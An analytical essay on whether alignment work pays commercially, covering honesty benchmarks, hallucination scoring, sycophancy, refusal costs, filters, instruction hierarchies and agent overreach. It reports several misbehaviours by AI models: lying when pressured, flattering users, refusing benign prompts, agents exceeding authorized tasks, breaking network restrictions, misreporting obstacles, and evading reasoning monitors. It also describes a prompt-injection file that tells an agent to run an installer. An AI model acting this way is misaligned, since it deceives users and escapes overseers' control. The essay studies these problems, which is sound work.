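*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of the pressure in a table. In one, the model's instructions privately state a fact and encourage the model to tell the user something else. In others, someone asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, invent statistics, write disinformation or stand by an earlier false statement.

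Ren and colleagues ran 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models they report individually, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, and no model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. All these models are now well out of date. Two checks suggest the method measures roughly what it should. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role it had been playing, whether it had told the truth, and its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 84% of cases.

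Across 27 models, the rank correlation with computing power used in training was 87.3% for accuracy on the neutral questions and −59.9% for honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model with no consistent belief cannot lie by this definition, and Ren and colleagues found that smaller models contradict themselves more often, so some of them may score as honest because their beliefs are inconsistent. Even so, the data provide no evidence that scale makes models more honest.

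A model can also become more honest without gaining knowledge. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful improved the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%. Adjusting the models' internal representations toward those they have when told to be honest improved the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. These methods taught the models no facts, so the direct spillover into capabilities was probably negligible, but they did not come close to eliminating lies.

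MASK also shows why some customers would not pay for honesty. In many of its scenarios, the person who wrote the prompt wants a falsehood that would deceive other people, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. A model that refuses to write it is less useful to that customer. Whether the model is also less aligned depends on whose intentions count, since the developer and the readers presumably want the truth.

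### Why tests reward guessing

Language models also say false things without lying. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech studied these "hallucinations", meaning plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

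Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination first to pretraining, a model's initial round of training. Any model can be used to sort valid statements from errors, by treating statements to which it gives a high probability as valid. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the error rate of this classifier. The classifier often fails on facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

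A model could still avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers tune models to do well on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. The expected score for guessing is

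$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times k$$

and the score for abstaining is 0. Without a penalty, *k* is 0 and the expected score is simply *p*, so guessing wins however unlikely the guess is to be right. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than nothing. With a penalty, guessing pays only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If *k* is 1, the random guess has an expected score of −0.99 and the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, setting the penalty at *t*/(1−*t*), and stating both in the question. A model then does best by answering exactly when its confidence is above *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

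Results from two of OpenAI's models show how much the rule matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26% and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and declined 1%. Applying different penalties to those results gives these scores per 100 questions:

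| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 13.3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older model scores higher only in the first row. It has two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer reverses the ranking. The newer model still guesses too much for a strict user, since fewer than half of its answers were right. The negative scores are a little unfair to both models, because neither was told about the penalties, and they might have declined more often if they had been.

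Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They therefore think that adding more hallucination tests would do little, and want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* shows that grading can easily separate wrong answers from unattempted ones, since it marks answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Someone still has to decide how to score the unattempted questions, which rankings by accuracy ignore.

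The paper proves that a test-taker under these rules should guess. It does not test whether models hallucinate less when developers change the rules, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the argument shows that calibration can lose a company sales. A buyer who compares models by accuracy will choose o4-mini, while one who has to clean up after wrong answers should choose gpt-5-thinking-mini.

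OpenAI also argues that it can be easier for a small model to identify questions it can't answer. A model with no ability in Māori can respond that it can't answer a question in Māori, while one with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Better calibration therefore doesn't require a more capable model, or necessarily produce one.

### The GPT-4o update

Graders can check a birthday more easily than they can check whether a business plan is promising or whether a user was right to quarrel with a friend, so developers often rely on how people react to the replies. Those reactions can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them. In April 2025, such reactions led OpenAI to release a sycophantic version of ChatGPT that it withdrew within days.

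OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The company trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

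Before the release, the model generally scored well on OpenAI's usual evaluations. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying a new version with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users.

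*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the version was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April.

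Vocal users complained right away. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day. Altman acknowledged that this version was also too flattering. The reporters write that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

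The episode complicates the idea that training on human feedback makes models both more aligned and easier to sell. The thumbs signal moved the model toward responses that people rated highly, as RLHF is supposed to do. It also produced a better product by the measures OpenAI watched most closely. But the product was less honest, and OpenAI's own rules for its models' behavior discouraged sycophancy.

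Reducing flattery can make a model less appealing to users. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competitive pressure was the greatest the company had ever faced. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

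Flattery also harmed the company. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, and OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits. These harms emerged months after the A/B test, and thumbs-up ratings could not have recorded them.

### Whether people prefer flattery

Experiments provide more careful evidence than one company's usage figures. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026; preprint 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people seeking advice about conflicts with others. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also took the poster's side 51% of the time on posts from a Reddit forum where people had asked whether they behaved badly and readers had decided that they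 had.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. People who received endorsement became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants also rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the source of those replies more. In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions.

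The study compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral replies, because participants tended to read those as approval. When people described their own conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so the endorsing model may sometimes have given the honest answer. The study shows that people like approval better than criticism, but not that they prefer flattery to honesty.

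*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) examines a choice that is closer to a purchase. In the study, 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice objective. So people seem to choose flattery for company rather than because they mistake it for better help.

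Adding more flattery may bring a developer little. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy above agreement, two told it to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. They tested all four on TruthfulQA while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer:

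| Version | Correct under pressure | Agreed with the user's opinion on a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 89.5% |

About 400 people then used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline, which may already have flattered people as much as they wanted. A model that abandons correct facts under pressure also does little visible harm in discussions of opinions and emails. People who had relied on the strongly sycophantic version for facts might have rated it differently.

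The effect on training data is also smaller than the GPT-4o case might suggest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favored well-written sycophantic responses over more accurate ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three collections of human ratings to see whether the agreement was justified in each case. On average, people preferred somewhat more validating responses, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Developers can probably train on human ratings without making a model sycophantic if they check which kinds of agreement the ratings reward.

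Some customers do penalize flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 1.3% of the online discussions of ChatGPT it studied raised a problem of trust. One user wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Others welcomed the validation, and some used the chatbot as a substitute for therapy. The people who complain want a judgment they can act on, and they can't tell from one compliment whether the model would have criticized worse work, so a short test of single replies will tend to miss the problem.

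### What customers reward

Buyers reward truthfulness when they can check an answer or would suffer from a wrong one. Correlations between TruthfulQA scores and general ability suggest that developers get much of this truthfulness by building more capable models. Calibration appeals to customers who act on a model's answers but puts off those who choose models by accuracy scores. Many people give lower ratings to a model that tells them they are in the wrong. Customers who want help deceiving someone else have good reason to avoid a model that won't lie.

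Step 2 therefore holds for only some kinds of honesty. Research that makes models more willing to contradict their users, or less willing to lie for them, may not increase revenue and could reduce it. Its indirect spillover would then be close to zero or negative, and the MASK experiments suggest that direct spillover can also be tiny. A strict rule would allow this research, which makes the "nearly all" in step 6 harder to defend. Such work is also less replaceable, because companies have little commercial reason to do it.

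The strongest reply is that candor is profitable in the long run. A company that avoids lawsuits and public embarrassment can raise money more easily, and OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before it releases a model. This benefit would count as spillover under a rule that includes even very faint indirect effects. But OpenAI had already been publicly embarrassed, and sued by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, when it set its goal of 5% more daily users. It was worried then that a less flattering model was failing to hold people's attention.

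ChatGPT's users can now choose among personalities that include "candid" and "friendly". The share of users who pick "candid" and keep it for months would be better evidence of demand for honesty than ratings people give after a single session with a chatbot, although a blunt tone is not the same as honesty.

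## Refusals and safeguards that make a model less useful

Much of what companies call safety work protects third parties, and the paying user gets no benefit or a worse product. For example, when a model refuses to help a user make a toxin, the refusal benefits the people she might have poisoned. By contrast, a model that tells a user her business plan is weak may annoy her, but she benefits from hearing it.

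Refusals count as alignment under the definition used here, because developers intend their models to withhold help with things like making toxins, even when a user wants it. Few people ask for such help, but the precautions can affect everyone else. Safety training may lower a model's accuracy, the model may refuse harmless requests by mistake, and any separate filters need computing power.

### What refusal training costs

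The loss of accuracy is clearest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version of the training data, DirectRefusal, every response was the same short piece of thinking followed by a flat refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the responses contained long reasoning. Training on either version took no more than 15 minutes on eight chips.

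The researchers then measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They also asked 1,000 new harmful questions and counted the harmful answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
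| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training, a form of capability work, more than tripled the model's rate of harmful answers, which created the need for a repair. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points.

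The capability lost to safety training varied a lot between models. With SafeChain, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost one point on GPQA, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

The refusals themselves may not have caused most of the loss. Every DirectRefusal example also taught the model to stop thinking early, which is a bad habit for competition mathematics, and the training included no ordinary problems to maintain other skills. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to training for reasoning first and safety afterwards. They also define harm broadly. For example, they count a request for the Spanish equivalent of the F-word as harmful, though refusing it does little to protect anyone.

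*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) claims to avoid the trade-off. Its method needs only a label on each training prompt, harmful or benign. The model first writes a short assessment of whether the request is safe, then answers or refuses. Training rewards it for refusing harmful prompts and penalizes it for refusing benign ones. It gets a second reward when a separate model rates its answer to a benign prompt as more helpful than average. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the three chat models tested. The first column shows the change in the success rate of jailbreaks on one test, where a fall is an improvement.

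| Model | Jailbreak success | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | Benign questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −25.2 | −0.1 | +4.4 | +6.7 | +2.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −11.6 | −2.1 | −8.3 | +10.0 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −26.8 | −1.6 | +2.9 | +7.9 | −3.2 |

AlphaAlign offers a much better tradeoff between refusals and usefulness than DirectRefusal, but the results don't fully support the paper's claim that the method maintains or improves general performance. One model lost eight points in mathematics, and the largest model made more mistakes on benign questions. The gains in following instructions probably come from the second reward, which trains for helpfulness directly. When the researchers removed it, general performance suffered.

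Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger models. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaAlign to three reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell by 2, 6 and 9 points respectively. The comparison may be unfair to AlphaAlign, because Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method and AlphaAlign's designers had worked with ordinary chat models. Still, the results give no sign that the loss disappears as models grow.

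Their own method deals with the conflict during training. At each step, the training data for safety and for reasoning each suggest a direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, called a gradient. If the two gradients conflict, the method removes the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

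Here *g_s* is the safety gradient, *g_r* is the reasoning gradient, and the angle brackets denote their inner product, which is negative when they conflict. Suppose *g_r* is (1, 0) and *g_s* is (−0.5, 1). The inner product is −0.5, so the formula adds 0.5 × (1, 0) and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 1). The model still moves toward safety in the second direction but no longer moves backward in the first. The guarantee is only approximate because small errors build up over many steps.

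With this method, the three models' average scores on the five tests changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, though the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on a coding test. The larger loss of usefulness came from refusals. When Sun and colleagues gave that model benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, it refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% after. Training on benign examples as well brought this down to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate. Ordinary users would meet far fewer wrong refusals, because few of their requests look so suspicious. SafeChain reduced wrong refusals to 2%, below the original rate, but made the model only a little safer. The average score on two safety tests rose from 52% to 59%, compared with 96% for Sun and colleagues' method.

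Other researchers are trying to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that such methods had reduced the loss without removing it. These methods aim to recover the performance a model had before safety training, whereas Anthropic reported gains beyond earlier performance from training large models to be helpful.

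### Filters around the model

A company can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, in which separate models, trained from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, screen for dangerous requests and answers. The paper reports that the filters blocked little ordinary traffic, but they wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. A research chemist might therefore run into the filters every day, even though a student revising for an exam would rarely notice them.

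Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so a company can prevent some wrong refusals by using more computing power. Anthropic now limits the extra computation by filtering in two stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models, a small probe checks the model's internal activity on every request, and only the traffic it flags goes to a full classifier. The first stage should add little computation, because the model has to compute that activity anyway.

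Wrong refusals can be common where harmless and dangerous material look alike. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for biological hazards, tested Claude models on toxin and benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins, 76%, but only 7% of the benign sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind, so it didn't hinder legitimate users but also gave no protection. The difference between Sonnet and Opus suggests that much of the burden on legitimate users comes from imprecise safeguards and that better ones could remove it.

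### One model, two sets of safeguards

It is usually hard to tell how much a safeguard reduces a model's usefulness, because models differ in many other ways. In September 2026 Anthropic released two models that make the comparison much easier. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can buy Fable, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to organizations it has vetted. Since the two are equally capable, any difference in what they do for users comes from the safeguards.

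Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. When Fable's safeguards are triggered, a weaker model usually finishes the task. The standard error is up to two points for each score, so the gap is probably real, though it could be 2 points or 8. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 52.3%. On this test, the safeguards removed more than half of the new model's lead over Opus 5, but Fable's buyers still got a better model than before.

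Anthropic found that Fable's performance on cybersecurity tasks was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, the older model to which most products send requests flagged by Fable's filters. Mythos, tested without safeguards, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Security companies and criminals might both pay well for that ability.

Anthropic tries to set Fable's restrictions according to who gains more from a skill. Fable will search source code for vulnerabilities, since people defending software usually have its source code. It will not search compiled programs, which are what attackers typically have, though Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to ask.

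Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, so a question about a lab result could be passed to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these handovers by about 85%. Professional biologists gained much less from the change, because questions in virology, toxicology and drug design still went to the weaker model.

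Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interventions by its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) calls these interventions a major criticism among developers. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards would step in about 60% less often in a typical coding session. Part of the reduction came from a looser policy rather than a more accurate filter, since Fable 5 had not been allowed to look for vulnerabilities.

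OpenAI imposed a similar restriction that week on the public version of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced cyber requests. Safeguards lose a company fewer sales when its strongest competitors have them too. A customer who leaves Claude because it won't write exploits will not get them from the public Astra either, so OpenAI's restriction reduces what Anthropic's refusals cost it. The restriction doesn't show how much OpenAI's own refusals cost OpenAI.

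### What the safeguards earn

The best argument that safeguards are commercially valuable is that they let Anthropic sell Fable 5 sooner. The company judged that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic says that without the broad filter, it would have delayed general release by weeks or months until it had better safeguards. If so, the filter frustrated biologists but brought in weeks or months of revenue from programmers, lawyers and other customers.

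Safeguards also help to win contracts. Many businesses insist that an AI supplier keep none of their data, but this makes it harder for the supplier to detect misuse. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes for people to review, so customers who cannot use Mythos directly can still pay for some of its capabilities.

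Developers also have legal reasons to add safeguards. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under a separate European code on labeling AI-generated content, it now adds an invisible watermark to its models' text. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality, so this protection for the public barely affects users.

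These benefits depend on what the company would have done without the safeguards. Fable's filters raised revenue if the alternative was a delayed release, but lowered it, at least until an accident or a lawsuit, if the alternative was a release without filters. Research on safeguards therefore has positive indirect spillover at a cautious company, which would have waited, and may have negative spillover at a reckless one. More precise filters make a model more useful in either case because they block fewer legitimate requests.

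AE Studio, a company that funds and carries out alignment research, argues in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* that alignment gives developers a competitive advantage, and lists ten techniques as evidence. Most of them make answers more accurate or models easier to steer, for instance by training a model to criticize wrong solutions. Only two of the descriptions mention harmlessness. Another technique averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF to limit the damage RLHF does to earlier skills. The essay concedes that not every alignment technique improves performance. Its examples are good evidence for the claim about techniques that serve the user, but provide little evidence about refusals.

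The argument that alignment cannot be separated from commercial usefulness is strongest for properties that serve the user. Research on following instructions succeeds only if the model does more of what a customer asks, so it can hardly avoid improving the product. The argument is weakest for properties that restrain the user, where success means withholding something that a customer may want and would pay for. Step 2, the claim that customers pay for aligned models, mostly fails for these properties, and the measured losses make direct spillover unlikely. Safeguards can still earn a company money by letting it release a model sooner. Whether a strict rule would forbid a given safeguard therefore depends on whether the company would have delayed the release without it, and Anthropic says it would have delayed Fable 5.

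## Agents that exceed their instructions and the decision to release them

When a chatbot misunderstands a request, the user can ignore the bad answer, but an agent can email the wrong person or delete a file before anyone notices. Refusals mostly protect third parties, whereas an agent that oversteps its authority often harms the customer, so customers have a reason to pay for control over what agents do.

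OpenAI advertises control as a feature. *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, calls the model the company's most aligned and tells customers they can more confidently delegate tasks such as filling out online forms and updating customer records. To support this, OpenAI describes a test it built after some of its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so the result is weak evidence that Astra always stays within bounds. But OpenAI probably wouldn't put the test near the top of a product launch if buyers didn't care about control.

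### Ranking instructions by source

An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as web pages, emails and software documentation. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in that text so that the agent will obey them. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source, which they called the instruction hierarchy. The model provider's instructions came first, then the user's, then any returned by a tool such as a search engine. OpenAI later added a level between the provider and the user for developers who build applications on its models.

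Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, state the rule formally in *IH-Challenge*:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *B*₀ is the set of all possible responses, and *C_i* is the set of responses that would satisfy the *i*-th source, counting from the most trusted. Each source narrows the set of allowed responses, but the model ignores any instruction that would leave none. Suppose the system message, which carries the provider's instructions, bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of a pixel. Some responses satisfy both, so the model should define a "picture element" without the banned word. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should refuse.

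The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple tasks that a program could grade, such as never using a certain word. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranking instruction, checked whether they worked and revised them. The researchers rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the higher-ranking instruction. They also included some ordinary tasks to protect its other skills.

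| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance on 16 tests of conflicting instructions | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to prompt injection on an internal OpenAI test | 44% | 100% |
| Success rate of human attackers (lower is better) | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 83% | 83% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 93% | 94% |
| Win rate against o1, an older model, on typical ChatGPT questions | 71% | 66% |
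| Score for a style that users like | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training made the model much harder to hijack and left its science and mathematics scores almost unchanged, so there is no sign of direct spillover. Its ordinary conversation got slightly worse. A company selling an agent with access to people's email would gladly accept this trade, but one selling only a chatbot would gain little from it. When the researchers left out the tasks that punish needless refusals, helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613, although resistance to hijacking rose a little further. The protection is also incomplete, since an attacking model that trained against the finished GPT-5-Mini gradually succeeded more often.

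In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, report a gap in the training data that companies use for this purpose. They divide a task into goals (what to do) and constraints (limits on how to do it), and found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals. They created 9,544 such conflicts. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in a pair of tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response wraps the user's request without carrying it out. A program can compute both the right and the wrong response, so nobody has to judge them.

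Resistance here is a model's score when instructions conflict divided by its score when they don't. A model that scores 60% with conflicts and 80% without has a resistance of 75%. Training on the new examples raised resistance by an average of 34.3 points for one small open model and 19.4 for another. The ratio would also rise if a model just got worse at ordinary tasks, so it is important to check ordinary performance too. Across eight benchmarks without conflicts, the average score rose by 1.7 points for the first model and fell by 1.1 for the second.

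One of the study's examples shows why a customer might want this training. The user asks an agent to analyze a software project, and a file in the project tells the reader to run an installer. The untrained model tried to run it, while the trained model summarized the project and asked before running anything. The study did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models. In a few cases, models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests that they had become too defensive.

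Agents may also need more levels of trust than these methods provide. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix the roles of system, user and tool during training, so the model has only a few levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which separate a user's standing settings from the current message and create ten pairs of sources that could conflict.

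Even a perfect ranking of instructions would not settle every case, because an agent can exceed its authority when no instructions conflict. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program may not think to tell it to stay off the company's other servers. The agent has to infer the limits of its authority from what the user probably intends.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was expected to go into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and to handle complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI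 pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it also sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

The model had become better at finishing tasks, which customers want. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* lists "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished, among the areas where the new model improved. Alignment as defined here includes both persistence and staying in bounds, since a user normally intends the agent to do both. The two can still conflict in training, because an agent that learns to push through obstacles may also push through those that somebody put there on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the balance remains difficult and that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

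OpenAI still had a new product by 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol, which *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) presents as a cheaper alternative to the flagship. The company planned to investigate what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra while it continued refining the underlying model. Around the same time, it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions. An agent that oversteps can therefore delay the development of later models as well as the sale of the current one.

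On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding work with less text for customers to pay for. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new Astra costs developers 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. It also reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work.

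The safety results were less impressive. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A similar problem was one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". The problem may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have accepted a similar one. Because the comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they do not show how far OpenAI corrected the shelved model, but they suggest that a new model can reach the market without being better aligned than the one it replaces.

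OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. If he is right, release tests are becoming a worse measure of how models behave in use.

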